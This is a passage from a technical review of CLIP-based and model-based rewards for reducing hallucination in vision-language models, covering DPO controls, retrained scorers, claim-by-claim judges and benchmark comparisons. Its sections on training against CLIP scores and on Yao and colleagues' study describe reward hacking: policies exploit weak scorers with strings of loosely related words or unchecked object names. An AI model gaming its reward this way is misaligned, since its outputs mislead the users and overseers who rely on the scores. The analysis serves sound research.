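Experiments with independent scorers give mixed results. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained a second VisVM for LLaVA-Next on scores from SigLIP instead of CLIP. CHAIR_S fell from 26.2% to 25.6%, a difference of three captions in 500, and coverage rose from 66.8% to 67.5%. They call this reduction significant, which overstates it. But the test may understate the value of a different encoder, because VisVM is a copy of LLaVA-Next and still uses CLIP's encoder to process images, even when trained on SigLIP scores. In CLIP-DPO, by contrast, using OpenAI's ViT-L/14 as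 the scorer worsened the AMBER results of a policy with nearly the same encoder, while using SigLIP improved them.

*Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (2026) also tested a shared encoder, with poor results. It used the raw score from LLaVA-1.5's own CLIP model as the reward and measured descriptions on AMBER. The share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 36.4% to 24.4%, but coverage fell from 51.0% to 41.7%, and CHAIR rose from 7.8 to 8.7. By a rough calculation, the model mentioned 18% fewer real objects and invented only 8% fewer, so it mostly said less. Wang, Yang and colleagues had found higher coverage with CLIP guidance on the same policy, so how a method uses the score probably matters as much as which encoder produced it. In the 2026 test, a reward model trained on deliberately induced hallucinations did much better, with a CHAIR of 3.9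 and coverage of 48.2%.

Newer methods still reward parts of a response but often replace CLIP as the judge. Chen, Yang and colleagues search over partial responses, build preference pairs and repeat DPO, much as CSR does, but their rewards come from the policy's own checks of its output. *CapRL* trained the 2025 policy Qwen2.5-VL-3B by rewarding captions for how useful they are. The newest policy in the CLIP-guided experiments is Qwen2-VL from 2024, and there seem to be no published results for CLIP sentence rewards on the much stronger models of 2026.

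## Whether the scorer's choices cause the improvement

The simplest control for the scorer's contribution is to train on the same pairs but randomly select which response in each pair counts as chosen. If the policy improved just as much, the CLIP scores could not be the cause. Neither CLIP-DPO nor Calibrated Self-Rewarding (CSR) includes this control. Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar control with a different scorer.

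### A control with random pairs

They trained Qwen3-VL-2B, a policy from 2025, with one round of DPO on its own responses. The prompts came from two captioning sets and two question sets, with 500 prompts in each and 16 sampled responses per prompt. Li and colleagues made preference pairs from these responses in three ways:

- **Scorer.** The response with the highest score beats the one with the lowest. The scorer is a single linear layer on the internal activations of Qwen3-VL-8B, trained to rate web captions above edited copies.
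- **Verified.** A correct response beats a wrong one. For captions, CHAIR itself decides which is which.
- **Random.** One randomly drawn response beats another.

The table gives results on 500 COCO photographs, with both CHAIR scores as percentages.

| Training pairs | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 44.6 | 8.3 | 245 |
| Scorer | 39.0 | 7.9 | 228 |
| Verified | 41.4 | 7.3 | 242 |
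| Random | 41.2 | 8.2 | 245 |

Random pairs lowered CHAIR_S, the share of captions with an invented object, about 60% as much as the scorer's pairs did and slightly more than the verified pairs did. But they barely changed CHAIR_I, the share of mentioned objects that are invented, while the verified pairs lowered it by one point. The scorer's pairs also shortened the captions by 7%, which by itself tends to lower CHAIR_S.

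Li and colleagues conclude that DPO on a policy's own responses mildly reduces hallucination whatever the labels are. That may be too strong, because the drop from 44.6% to 41.2% with random pairs is a net change of 17 captions and could be chance. The paper gives confidence intervals for the question-answering results but not for CHAIR. If training switched one caption in five between having an invented object and having none, chance alone could produce a net change of up to about 20 captions. The scorer's drop of 28 captions exceeds that, but its lead of 11 over random pairs does not.

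If the effect is real, it needs an explanation, because updates from random labels should cancel on average. With only 1,999 pairs, though, they don't cancel exactly, and the policy can start to memorise arbitrary choices. Training on random labels could therefore help or harm the policy, depending on which labels were drawn.

DPO may also change the policy in a way that doesn't depend on the labels. Yang and colleagues cite several studies in which DPO made even the chosen responses less likely. If both sampled descriptions become less likely, other text must become more likely, and that text might contain fewer invented objects. Li and colleagues didn't test any mechanism. Repeating the run with several sets of random labels would distinguish this explanation from a chance effect of one set of labels, because only a label-independent effect should remain when the results are averaged.

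### Why this was not a test of CLIP-DPO

CLIP was not used to make these pairs. The policy, the captions and the amount of data also differ from those in CLIP-DPO, which used 750,000 pairs. And Li and colleagues drew new random pairs instead of relabelling the scorer's pairs, so their control removes both the choice of which responses to compare and the choice of a winner. In CLIP-DPO, the filters for score, length and gap would still shape the data even if the winners were picked at random.

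A bigger limitation is that their scorer was poor at choosing captions. In four tests where it chose one of 16 candidate captions, an average of about 40% of its picks contained an invented object, compared with about 39% of random picks and about 8% for a perfect judge. A scorer with no skill at this task is unlikely to beat random labels in training. CLIP seems to have more skill, at least on single sentences, since Wang, Yang and colleagues reduced hallucination in LLaVA-1.5's descriptions just by letting CLIP choose each sentence.

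The same scorer ranked a caption above a copy with one planted error at least 93% of the time, yet it couldn't tell which of 16 real captions was the most truthful. Li and colleagues found that the planted error moved the score by only 0.3 to 1.1 times the standard deviation of scores among captions of the same image. Most of the direct evidence for CLIP, including Ouali and colleagues' own test, also comes from captions that differ by one planted error. Accuracy on such captions can greatly overstate how well a scorer ranks a policy's own descriptions, which differ in many ways at once.

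### Errors that CLIP can and cannot see

A second experiment by Li and colleagues gives some idea of what a policy might miss if its training signal covered only the errors that CLIP detects. They sorted pairs of web captions and automatically edited copies by how much the edit lowered the CLIP score. They then trained two linear scorers on the activations of Qwen3-VL-2B, one using the quarter of pairs with the largest drops and the other using the quarter with the smallest, with 15,000 pairs each.

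The table shows the percentage of response pairs in which each scorer preferred the better response. The first column averages five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, and the other two cover parts of VL-RewardBench.

| Trained on | General | Hallucination | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors visible to CLIP | 60.3 | 78.4 | 56.8 |
| Errors invisible to CLIP | 59.7 | 72.0 | 63.4 |

(The paper doesn't say outright which of these two scorers is which. The assignment here follows its labelled results for the 4B model, where the CLIP-visible scorer also leads, by 63.1 to 61.5 on the general benchmark and by 76.5 to 72.1 on hallucination.)

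The two scorers are nearly tied on the general benchmark but have learned different things. The CLIP-visible scorer leads by 6.4 points on the hallucination part, which is unlikely to be chance with 749 pairs. It trails on the reasoning part, but that could be chance because there are only 317 pairs. When the scorers chose among a policy's own responses, the CLIP-visible scorer picked captions with fewer invented objects than Li and colleagues' standard 8B scorer did, by 3.8 points of CHAIR_S, but it was 2.9 points worse at choosing answers to questions.

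This is fairly good news for CLIP-based training. A scorer trained on the ordinary mixture of edits reached 76.9% on hallucination, so restricting the data to errors that CLIP can detect did not hurt performance there. The restriction may reduce ability on other tasks, and an average over many tasks could hide the loss.

The experiment provides limited evidence about using CLIP to choose between captions, for two reasons. First, every label was correct because the original caption was always preferred to its edited copy. CLIP only sorted the pairs, whereas in CLIP-DPO its scores also determine which caption is preferred, sometimes incorrectly. Second, many of the invisible errors were invisible only because they came after CLIP's token limit, and they weren't necessarily subtle. The experiment therefore partly compares errors early in a long caption with errors late in one.

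Li and colleagues also used CLIP scores to choose which of the original captions to train on. Training on the highest-scoring quarter gave 68.5% on Multimodal RewardBench, compared with 69.8% for a random quarter and 67.8% for the lowest-scoring quarter. Choosing captions with high CLIP scores therefore worked no better than choosing them at random.

### Who wrote the responses

Another possible cause of improvement is that the training responses came from the policy itself. Yang and colleagues argue that such on-policy data is crucial for DPO. Their argument starts from the penalty that DPO inherits from reinforcement learning, which measures how far the policy π has moved from the reference model:

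$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

If the reference model gives a response almost no probability, a policy incurs a large penalty for giving it noticeable probability. If the reference probability were zero, the policy could never learn the response. Language models give every text some probability, so ordinary training has a weaker version of this problem.

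Suppose an outside expert writes the chosen response, and the policy gives it a log-probability of −250, compared with about −50 for its own responses (invented figures). A few updates raise the expert's response to −200 and leave the rejected one unchanged. With β at 0.1, the margin is now 0.1 × 50 = 5, and the pair's weight in the next DPO update falls from 0.5 to 0.007. The pair then has little further effect on training, although the policy is still extremely unlikely to write anything like the expert's response.

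To address this, Yang and colleagues first fine-tune the policy on the expert's responses, so that it becomes more likely to generate them, and then apply DPO. They tested this on LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023, with 4,800 examples that included GPT-4V's corrections of the model's answers. The table gives the percentage of AMBER descriptions with an invented object.

| Training | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B |
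|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 31.8 |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2 | 21.4 |
| DPO only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.6 | 12.8 |

The effect of on-policy data is smaller than the twofold difference in error rate between the last two rows suggests, because the first stage also trains the policy on GPT-4V's corrections, and that stage reduces hallucination by a third even without DPO. If the two stages worked independently, each removing the same proportion of errors as it does alone, the combined rates would be about 15% and 19%. The actual rates are lower, which is some sign that the first stage makes DPO more effective.

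Their comparison of existing methods has a similar problem. POVID, which trains the policy to prefer reference answers over copies with errors added by GPT-4V, left the rate at 34.3% for the 7B model. RLAIF-V, which compares the policy's own responses, lowered it to 16.2%. But RLAIF-V also used a larger vision-language model as its judge, so we can't attribute the difference to on-policy data alone.

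CSR trains on the policy's own responses, which may well have made the CLIP rankings more effective. On-policy data can't replace the rankings, because the responses alone don't indicate which ones are better. CLIP-DPO is harder to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' account. The MobileVLM policies trained on captions from their own model family, and their descriptions hardly improved. LLaVA's descriptions improved a lot after it trained on captions from the MobileVLM family, which were off-policy for LLaVA. LLaVA had far more errors to remove, so this doesn't refute the account, but the source of the text in the pairs clearly wasn't the main factor in CLIP-DPO.

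CLIP-DPO made LLaVA more reluctant to say "yes" and lowered its coverage, but the scorer may not be the cause, since two methods that don't use CLIP scores had similar effects. Yang and colleagues' full method lowered the 7B model's coverage from 51.6% to 47.9% and made it answer "yes" less often on POPE, where its accuracy on the adversarial questions fell from 84.9% to 82.6%. RLAIF-V shows the same pattern, with coverage of 50.4% and an accuracy of 81.6%. This caution may be a common result of using DPO to reduce hallucination.

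### Length and style

A policy can also learn from differences in length or style that happen to correlate with the preference label. *VaPR* measures such differences in five preference datasets, including CSR's. The two responses in a CSR pair differ in length by 27 tokens on average, compared with 3 to 18 in the other four datasets. The rejected response is longer in 62% of CSR's pairs.

CSR's rejected responses are about 9 tokens longer than its chosen ones on average. When the rejected response is the longer of the two, the average gap is 29 tokens, and when the chosen one is longer, it is 23. A policy could therefore lower its loss a little by writing shorter responses, which would also tend to lower CHAIR. After CSR, LLaVA-1.5 7B wrote slightly shorter responses, but the 13B model wrote longer ones, so this length bias can't explain both results.

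The printed formula for CSR's reward is a sum that should usually favour longer responses, so the figures also support the suspicion that the reward used differs from the printed formula or that the candidates have equal numbers of sentences.

Differences in wording are a less convincing concern. Turning one response in a CSR pair into the other takes 97 word edits on average, compared with 6 in VaPR's own dataset, where GPT-4o changed only the facts relevant to the question. But two independent descriptions of the same image will differ in many words anyway. Those differences make the signal noisier, and they teach the policy a habit only if they are more common among the preferred responses or among the rejected ones. VaPR's edit distance can't show whether this is the case.

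The paper has more direct evidence about POVID. During training on POVID's pairs, the policy very quickly learned to rank every chosen response above its rejected counterpart, whereas on VaPR's pairs it improved gradually. POVID's rejected responses were also less probable under the original policy. Both observations could mean that the policy had found an easy cue such as length or style, or that GPT-4V's errors were blatant. The paper offers no such training curve for CSR and only warns that the same thing could happen.

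In VaPR, fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5 7B on the chosen responses alone lowered its scores on all ten benchmarks, while DPO on the same responses paired with false versions raised nine of the ten. The chosen responses came from LLaVA's original training data, so the model had little new to learn from them. The improvement must have come from the contrast with the false versions, much as in the text-only experiment of *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*.

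In an independent evaluation on the same ten benchmarks, CSR's released 7B model averages 44.1, compared with 43.8 for the original LLaVA-1.5. The entire increase comes from a 4.7-point gain on one open-ended question set, and the other nine scores fall slightly on average. Most of these benchmarks don't measure hallucination in long descriptions, where CSR helped most, but the much larger average gain reported in CSR's own paper evidently depends on the choice of tests.

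### Training hard against a CLIP score

Another way to find out what a CLIP score rewards is to train a captioner to maximize it. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (Cho, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) did this with online reinforcement learning, in which the model repeatedly generates new captions and is trained on their scores. The captioner was a small network trained on COCO, far weaker than a vision-language model.

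At each step, the captioner wrote two captions for an image, one using greedy decoding and the other using beam search, which tracks several partial captions and returns the most probable complete one. Training made the beam-search caption more likely if it had the higher CLIPScore, in proportion to the difference, and less likely if it had the lower score. The reward had no penalty for moving away from the original captioner.

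The table compares the results with those of the same captioner trained only to imitate human captions. CIDEr measures how closely captions match the wording of reference captions. The last column shows how often a CLIP model could find the right image from the caption alone.

| Reward | CLIPScore | CIDEr | Right image ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 0.758 | 110.3 | 21.8% |
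| CLIPScore | 0.860 | 11.2 | 42.5% |
| CLIPScore and grammar | 0.793 | 71.0 | 35.8% |

By CLIP's measure, captions from a model trained on CLIPScore alone are better than human captions, which retrieved the right image only 29.5% of the time. Yet many of the model's captions are barely English. The caption for a photograph of aircraft at an airport ends "with fog outside a terminal window motion position area motionn". The captions mention real details, such as the fog, but CLIP rewards strings of loosely related words and barely penalizes broken sentences. This failure would be expected when a model is optimized against a bag-of-words scorer.

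Cho and colleagues fixed most of this by teaching CLIP some grammar. They made ungrammatical captions by repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words in human ones. They then added a small network to CLIP's text encoder and trained the two together to tell these captions from the originals, while continuing CLIP's usual training. The new reward is

$$R = 2 \times \text{CLIPScore} + g$$

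where g is the estimated probability that the caption is grammatical. The airport photograph now got "a lot of airplanes parked on a wet airport terminal".

People compared these captions with those of the imitation-trained captioner on 50 images. They preferred the new captions' descriptions of attributes by 57% to 37%, but were almost evenly split on relations, at 45% to 44%. The benefit of the CLIP reward was thus largest for attributes, which CLIP detects fairly well, and absent for relations, which it detects poorly. Cho and colleagues didn't measure hallucination, so their study can't show whether the extra details were more often true.

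### Why one round of DPO applies less pressure

Training a captioner with a CLIP reward doesn't have to ruin its language. *Revisiting Image Captioning Training Paradigm via Direct CLIP-based Optimization* (Moratelli, Caffagni et al., 2024) compares training methods on a similar small captioner, using the same reward for each. In the paper's own method, DiCO, the captioner writes five captions per image, and the one with the highest CLIPScore is the winner. The loss is like DPO's, except that a weighted average of the other four captions replaces the single rejected response.

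| Training | CLIPScore | CIDEr | Grammatical captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.758 | 126.6 | not reported |
| Reinforcement learning, as in Cho and colleagues | 0.865 | 1.1 | 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty (PPO) | 0.732 | 2.3 | not reported |
| DiCO | 0.837 | 82.6 | 95.4% |

DiCO achieved about three quarters of the increase in CLIPScore while keeping nearly all captions grammatical. PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, also collapsed, even with a penalty for diverging from the original captioner. Its CLIPScore fell too, so the collapse looks more like failed training than reward hacking.

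DPO limits the pressure to raise the score because it uses only the order of the scores (unless it adds a weighting like DiCO's) and gives a pair less and less weight once the policy clearly prefers the winner. In Cho and colleagues' reinforcement learning setup, the strength of an update scales with the score difference, however far the captioner has already moved. When Moratelli and colleagues raised β, captions stayed closer to the original captioner's and CLIPScore rose less.

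CLIP-DPO should be even less likely to produce text that exploits the scorer, because its captions are fixed before training starts. DiCO writes new captions at every step, so a quirk that raises the score can appear in the next batch, score well again and become more common. In a single offline round, the scorer only ranks text that ordinary models have already written, so it can't reward a string like "motion position area" unless a candidate already contains it.

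Cho and colleagues' reinforcement learning raised the average CLIP score, measured as 100 times the cosine similarity, by about 4 points. By comparison, if the scores of ten candidate captions have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best will be only about 1.5 points above average. DPO can push a policy beyond its chosen examples, but nothing checks or rewards the captions it writes when that happens.

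CSR falls between training on a fixed set of responses and online training. It samples new responses in every round, so small shifts can add up. Its hallucination rates didn't rise over five rounds, but online training updates the model on new captions thousands of times.

DPO can still degrade a policy despite its lower pressure. Yang and colleagues' method includes an extra loss term that trains the policy to assign a response lower probability when part of the image is masked. Without that term, the 7B model got stuck repeating a word or sentence in 15.7% of its AMBER descriptions, compared with 0.6% with it. The training was offline DPO and used no CLIP score, so repetition in a CLIP-trained policy isn't necessarily caused by the scorer.

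### Weak visual checks on newer models

The captioners in these experiments were tiny, and a stronger model might be less easily misled. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested larger models, though not with CLIP, in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. They used online reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on questions about images, including some questions the models should refuse to answer. They then had a much larger model judge how many responses earned their reward by a shortcut, which they call reward hacking.

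One reward compared keywords in the response with those in a reference answer. Another added a keyword-based check for visual evidence and a penalty for hallucination. The table gives the percentage of responses judged to be reward hacking.

| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer keywords | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| Answer keywords and visual check | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

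Larger models took fewer shortcuts, but the visual check increased the shortcut rate at every size. Yao and colleagues explain that a policy can satisfy the check by mentioning likely objects without checking the image for them. On questions about charts, they used a vision-language model to check the evidence instead, and the rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They attribute the opposite results to the reliability of the check, which is plausible, but the task also differed.

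A CLIP score is better than a keyword check because it depends on the image, so naming an absent object usually lowers it. But a caption that names the right things scores much the same if it swaps their colours or gets their positions or relations wrong. Online training against a raw CLIP score would do little to make even a strong policy get those details right, and the policy would keep raising its score by naming more things for as long as training continued.

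## Retrained scorers and other judges

Training on a score can't correct errors that don't affect the score. One option is to retrain CLIP, as with NegCLIP, the linear map on CLIP's text vectors, and the fine-tuning on OHD-Caps. Another is to replace CLIP with a model that processes image and text together, which takes far more compute per caption.

### Raw CLIP as a guide

*Seeing is Believing* (Deng, Chen and Hooi, 2024) tested CLIP on sentences written by three policies from 2023, whereas most tests of CLIP use planted errors. CLIP scores separated sentences with an invented object from the others better than the policy's own likelihood did, especially late in a response. The rate of first errors also rose in later sentences, so earlier mistakes can't be the only reason that late sentences are worse.

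They then used CLIP to choose sentences during writing, much as Wang, Yang and colleagues did later. Their method, CLIP-Guided Decoding, keeps three partial responses, samples three next sentences for each, and retains the best three of the nine results. The score of a partial response with t sentences is

$$F = 0.01 \times \text{average log-probability per token} + 0.99 \times \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\cos(\text{image}, \text{sentence}_i)$$

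Because the formula averages over sentences, a longer response gets no bonus. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5 7B on COCO photographs.

| Guide | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 | 13.1 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| SigLIP | 29.7 | 8.1 |

With SigLIP, coverage fell only from 81.3% to 79.0% and responses shrank from 80 words to 77, so most of the improvement isn't due to saying less. Each response took 19 seconds instead of 4. On MM-Vet, guidance helped with most skills but made answers about spatial relations worse, as expected from the tests of CLIP on positions.

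### Retraining CLIP on the policy's own mistakes

NegCLIP and the OHD-Caps models were trained on captions altered by a rule or GPT-4, and a policy's real mistakes may differ from those alterations. Li and colleagues found that retraining their linear scorer on the policy's own checked captions lowered CHAIR by 5.1 points when the scorer was used to choose among candidates. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* takes a similar approach with CLIP in its PSRD method, which uses LLaVA-1.5 7B both to generate the training text and to judge it.

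LLaVA describes COCO images under four conditions, pairing a clean or noisy image with an ordinary prompt or one that invites plausible additions. A parser splits the descriptions into short phrases. LLaVA then uses the clean image to classify each phrase as accurate or inaccurate, and the probability of its answer serves as a confidence score. This produced about 400,000 phrases labelled true and 40,000 labelled false. On a sample of 3,407, the labels agreed with AMBER's automatic evaluation tool 87% of the time.

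Training compares a true and a false phrase for the same image. Write c⁺ and c⁻ for their cosines with the image, and p⁺ and p⁻ for LLaVA's confidence in the two labels. The first loss raises the true phrase above the false one:

$$L_1 = -p^+p^-\log\frac{e^{c^+}}{e^{c^+}+e^{c^-}}$$

The second penalises any gap smaller than 0.3:

$$L_2 = p^+p^-\max(0,\; c^- - c^+ + 0.3)$$

The third takes two false phrases for the same image, with text vectors t₁ and t₂, and pulls them together:

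$$L_3 = p_1^-p_2^-\,(1-\cos(t_1,t_2))$$

The total is L₁ + 2.4L₂ + 0.1L₃. The confidences reduce the influence of doubtful labels. A pair with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 gets a weight of 0.72, while one with 0.6 and 0.55 gets 0.33.

The required gap of 0.3 is very large for CLIP, whose scores for true and false captions often differ by only a few hundredths. The third loss may also teach CLIP which phrases are usually false, such as those about things in the background, instead of how to check them against the image. CLIP's text encoder doesn't receive the image, so it can only group false phrases by their wording or subject.

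The paper tested the retrained scorer on two sets of sentences labelled as accurate or hallucinated. AMBER HalDet contains sentences generated by LLaVA-1.5 7B, and MHal-Detect contains human-annotated image descriptions. FG-CLIP is a scorer designed for fine detail.

| Scorer | AMBER HalDet, accuracy | AMBER HalDet, F1 | MHal-Detect, accuracy | MHal-Detect, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FG-CLIP | 53.1 | 64.2 | 60.6 | 66.1 |
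| Untuned CLIP | 75.0 | 84.7 | 68.9 | 78.7 |
| Retrained CLIP | 80.5 | 88.7 | 72.0 | 81.7 |

These figures are hard to trust. All three scorers judged the same sentences, so the share in the positive class should be the same for each. The reported accuracy, precision and recall on AMBER HalDet instead imply a share of 45% for FG-CLIP, 78% for the untuned CLIP and 87% for the retrained one. If 87% is correct, labelling every sentence positive would have been more accurate than using the retrained scorer. The text also reports an accuracy gain of up to 8.9%, while the table shows gains of 5.5 and 3.1 points. The effect on LLaVA's output is better evidence.

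### Steering with the retrained scorer

PSRD leaves the policy unchanged and intervenes as it starts each phrase, because LLaVA's errors are most frequent at the beginning of phrases. It works in three steps:

1. The policy writes the phrase from each of its five most probable first tokens. PSRD accepts the first version that scores above 30.
2. If none does, PSRD strengthens the image's influence on the wording by contrasting the policy's predictions with those it makes for a distorted copy of the image.
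3. If every attempt fails, PSRD keeps the highest-scoring version from the first step.

For the second step, PSRD uses a small trial to estimate how much contrast it needs. Suppose a phrase scores 26 with no contrast and 28 at a strength of 0.5. The score rises 4 points per unit of strength, so the remaining 2 points should need another 0.5. PSRD adds a 10% margin to that increase and tries a strength of 1.05.

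The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5 7B on AMBER.

| Guidance | CHAIR | Responses with an invented object | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 | 36.4 | 51.0 |
| Raw CLIP | 8.7 | 24.4 | 41.7 |
| Retrained CLIP | 3.9 | 20.1 | 48.2 |
| Retrained CLIP, no contrast step | 3.5 | 14.7 | 41.7 |
| Retrained CLIP, acting later in the phrase | 6.1 | 33.6 | 47.5 |

The second and fourth rows have the same low coverage, but CHAIR is 8.7 with raw CLIP and 3.5 with the retrained version. Most of PSRD's benefit seems to come from having several first tokens to choose from, because CHAIR stayed between 8.3 and 8.5 when it could use only the most probable one.

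The main CHAIR result of 3.9 is probably a little low by chance. Thirteen other settings of the training losses gave values from 4.0 to 5.2, and the average over all fourteen is 4.5. Removing any one loss raised CHAIR to between 4.9 and 5.3, barely outside that range, so we can't conclude from the ablations that all three losses are necessary. The improvement over unguided writing is much larger than this variation.

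PSRD requires retraining CLIP, which took 7.5 hours on eight GPUs, and takes four times as long to generate text as M3ID, another method that intervenes during decoding. On LLaVA-Next 7B, PSRD reduced CHAIR from 7.1 to 4.7, but it also reduced coverage from 55.8% to 45.3%.

### Why CHAIR rose with raw CLIP

Raw CLIP reduced the number of responses with an invented object by a third, yet CHAIR got worse. This is possible because AMBER calculates CHAIR for each response and then averages. A response with no invented objects counts as zero, so the average is the share of responses with an invented object multiplied by the typical share of invented objects within those responses:

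- Without guidance, 36.4% × 21% = 7.8%.
- With raw CLIP, 24.4% × 36% = 8.7%.

Fewer responses named invented objects, but in those that did, invented objects made up a larger share of the objects named. Leaving out real objects can cause some of this increase. A response that names four real objects and one invented one has a CHAIR of 20%. If it leaves out two of the real ones, its CHAIR rises to 33%.

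The 18% fall in coverage can explain only part of the rise from 21% to 36%, though. If each of these responses had lost 18% of its real objects, the figure would have reached only about 25%. Raw CLIP must also have left more invented objects in each faulty response, or removed an unusually large share of its real objects.

Deng and colleagues used the same CLIP model with the same policy, and CHAIR_I fell from 13.1% to 8.8%. Their benchmark was different, but they also compared whole sentences with one another and kept the best, whereas PSRD requires short phrases to pass a fixed threshold. Raw CLIP scores for sentences are usually between 20 and 30, so a threshold of 30 would reject most true phrases along with the false ones. The PSRD paper doesn't say whether it lowered the threshold for this baseline. If it didn't, the threshold contributed to the baseline's poor result, along with the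 scorer.

### Asking a model whether the caption is true

Retraining leaves CLIP's basic design in place, in which a caption becomes a single vector before any comparison with the image. A vision-language model can instead relate each word to particular parts of the picture. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, turn such a model into a scorer with one question:

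VQAScore = probability of "Yes" to "Does this figure show '[caption]'? Please answer yes or no."

Lin and colleagues trained CLIP-FlanT5 to score how well a caption matches an image. They tested it on Winoground, where each item has two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order. A scorer passes an item only if it matches both captions to the right pictures and both pictures to the right captions. Random guessing passes 16.7% of items, and people pass 85.5%.

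| Skill | CLIP ViT-L/14 | VQAScore, LLaVA-1.5 13B | VQAScore, CLIP-FlanT5 11B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 13.0 | 53.6 | 59.4 |
| Spatial relations | 8.5 | 47.6 | 57.3 |
| Actions | 11.1 | 27.8 | 44.4 |
| Counting | 7.8 | 29.4 | 54.9 |
| Negation | 0.0 | 40.0 | 60.0 |

(The first three rows leave out items that also need advanced skills such as counting. The negation scores are all multiples of 20, so that category may be very small.)

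Preference training only requires choosing between captions for a fixed picture. On that part of the test, where guessing would score 25%, CLIP scored 27.8%, LLaVA-1.5 45.5% and CLIP-FlanT5 60.0%. VQAScore catches many more of the errors on which CLIP is weakest, but people still do far better, at 89.5%.

Both of the larger models take their image features from a CLIP encoder. Their success with attributes therefore supports the finding of Koishigarina and colleagues that CLIP's image encoder captures which property belongs to which object, but the cosine similarity between the image and text embeddings doesn't reflect this information. Their success also means LLaVA-1.5 could judge its own captions for swapped colours better than CLIP could.

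VQAScore also works for choosing images. *GenAI-Bench* (2024) used scorers to pick the best of nine generated images for a prompt, and VQAScore's choices raised human ratings more than the other scorers' choices did, including CLIPScore's.

VQAScore's main drawback is that it needs much more computation than CLIP. CLIP can encode a picture once and compare it with any number of captions using little computation, but VQAScore has to run a model with 11 or 13 billion parameters on every caption. That model is larger than the 7-billion-parameter policies in most of the training studies.

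Such models are also biased. LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes" to 80% of a set of Winoground questions whose correct answer was "No". Comparing the probability of "Yes" for each caption, instead of the answers themselves, helps because a general tendency to say "Yes" raises both captions' scores.

### Checking one claim at a time

A single question still produces a single score for the whole text, which is a problem for long descriptions. In *RLAIF-V*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) checked each claim separately. They sampled several responses per prompt from LLaVA-1.5 7B, and a language model listed the factual claims in each response and rephrased them as yes-or-no questions for LLaVA-NeXT 34B to answer. A response's score is minus the number of claims for which "No" was more probable than "Yes", and the response with fewer such claims becomes the chosen one.

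For the photograph of a man in a red shirt beside a blue car, CLIP gives almost the same score to the true caption and to one that swaps the two colours. A claim checker would test the swapped caption with the questions "Is the man's shirt blue?" and "Is the car red?", and a competent one would reject both claims. It would reject none of the claims in the true caption, so the true caption would clearly rank higher.

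Yu and colleagues compared this with asking for one overall score per response. Agreement is the share of pairs in which people judged the chosen response at least as good as the rejected one. The last column shows the percentage of Object HalBench responses that contained an invented object after training.

| Judge | Agreement | Responses with an invented object |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 54.5 |
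| 34B model, whole response | 66.7 | 53.1 |
| 34B model, claim by claim | 96.7 | 20.6 |
| 12B model, claim by claim | 90.0 | 33.0 |

These percentages somewhat overstate agreement because they count ties as agreement. Still, the same 34-billion-parameter judge was almost useless when it rated whole responses and very effective when it checked claims, which suggests that using a bigger judge doesn't make up for giving it a task that is too hard.

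Splitting a caption into questions can destroy its meaning when that meaning depends on who does what. Lin and colleagues tried three splitting methods with LLaVA-1.5 as the judge, and all three did worse than guessing at choosing captions on Winoground. For "someone talks on the phone angrily while another person sits happily", one method asked whether someone was talking on the phone, which is true of both pictures in the pair. Splitting suits long descriptions made up of many separate facts.

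Counting rejected claims also favours responses with fewer claims. Yu and colleagues dropped pairs with very short chosen responses until the average length difference was under one word. They also tried using the percentage of rejected claims instead of the count, but agreement fell to 83.3%.

After four rounds of training, the share of responses with an invented object fell to 10.5% on Object HalBench, below the 34B judge's 12.6%. In a human check of 146 responses that covered every kind of hallucination, the rate fell only from 67.1% to 44.5%. Tests for invented objects evidently miss most of the remaining errors.

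Collecting the preference data took 48 hours, and training took 6 hours on eight A100 GPUs. The judge doesn't have to be stronger than the policy. OmniLMM, a 12-billion-parameter policy, reduced its hallucination rate from 19.4% to 4.5% by checking its own claims.

### Comparing results on AMBER

The table compares methods on LLaVA-1.5 7B. The last column is CHAIR divided by the share of responses with an invented object, which gives the typical share of invented objects in a faulty response.

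| Method | Source of the signal | CHAIR | Responses with an invented object | Coverage | Invented share in faulty responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.8 | 36.4 | 51.0 | 21 |
| CLIP-DPO | Raw CLIP ranking | 3.7 | 16.6 | 47.8 | 22 |
| PSRD | Retrained CLIP, no training of the policy | 3.9 | 20.1 | 48.2 | 19 |
| RLAIF-V | 34B model, claim by claim | 2.9 | 16.0 | 50.2 | 18 |
| HSA-DPO | Detector trained on GPT-4 and GPT-4V labels | 2.1 | 13.4 | 47.3 | 16 |

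HSA-DPO uses a 40-billion-parameter detector to find hallucinated sentences and a 34-billion-parameter model to rewrite them. Its row needs particular caution because the published model may be the 13B version of LLaVA. The figures for the other trained models come from the PSRD paper, which copied them from earlier work without rerunning the models. Yang and colleagues report nearly the same results for RLAIF-V.

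On the captioning part of AMBER, CLIP-DPO's share of faulty responses is only 0.6 percentage points higher than RLAIF-V's, or about six responses out of 1,004, even though its scorer is a small fraction of the size of RLAIF-V's judge. But this comparison favours CLIP, because the captioning part counts only invented objects, the kind of error that CLIP detects best.

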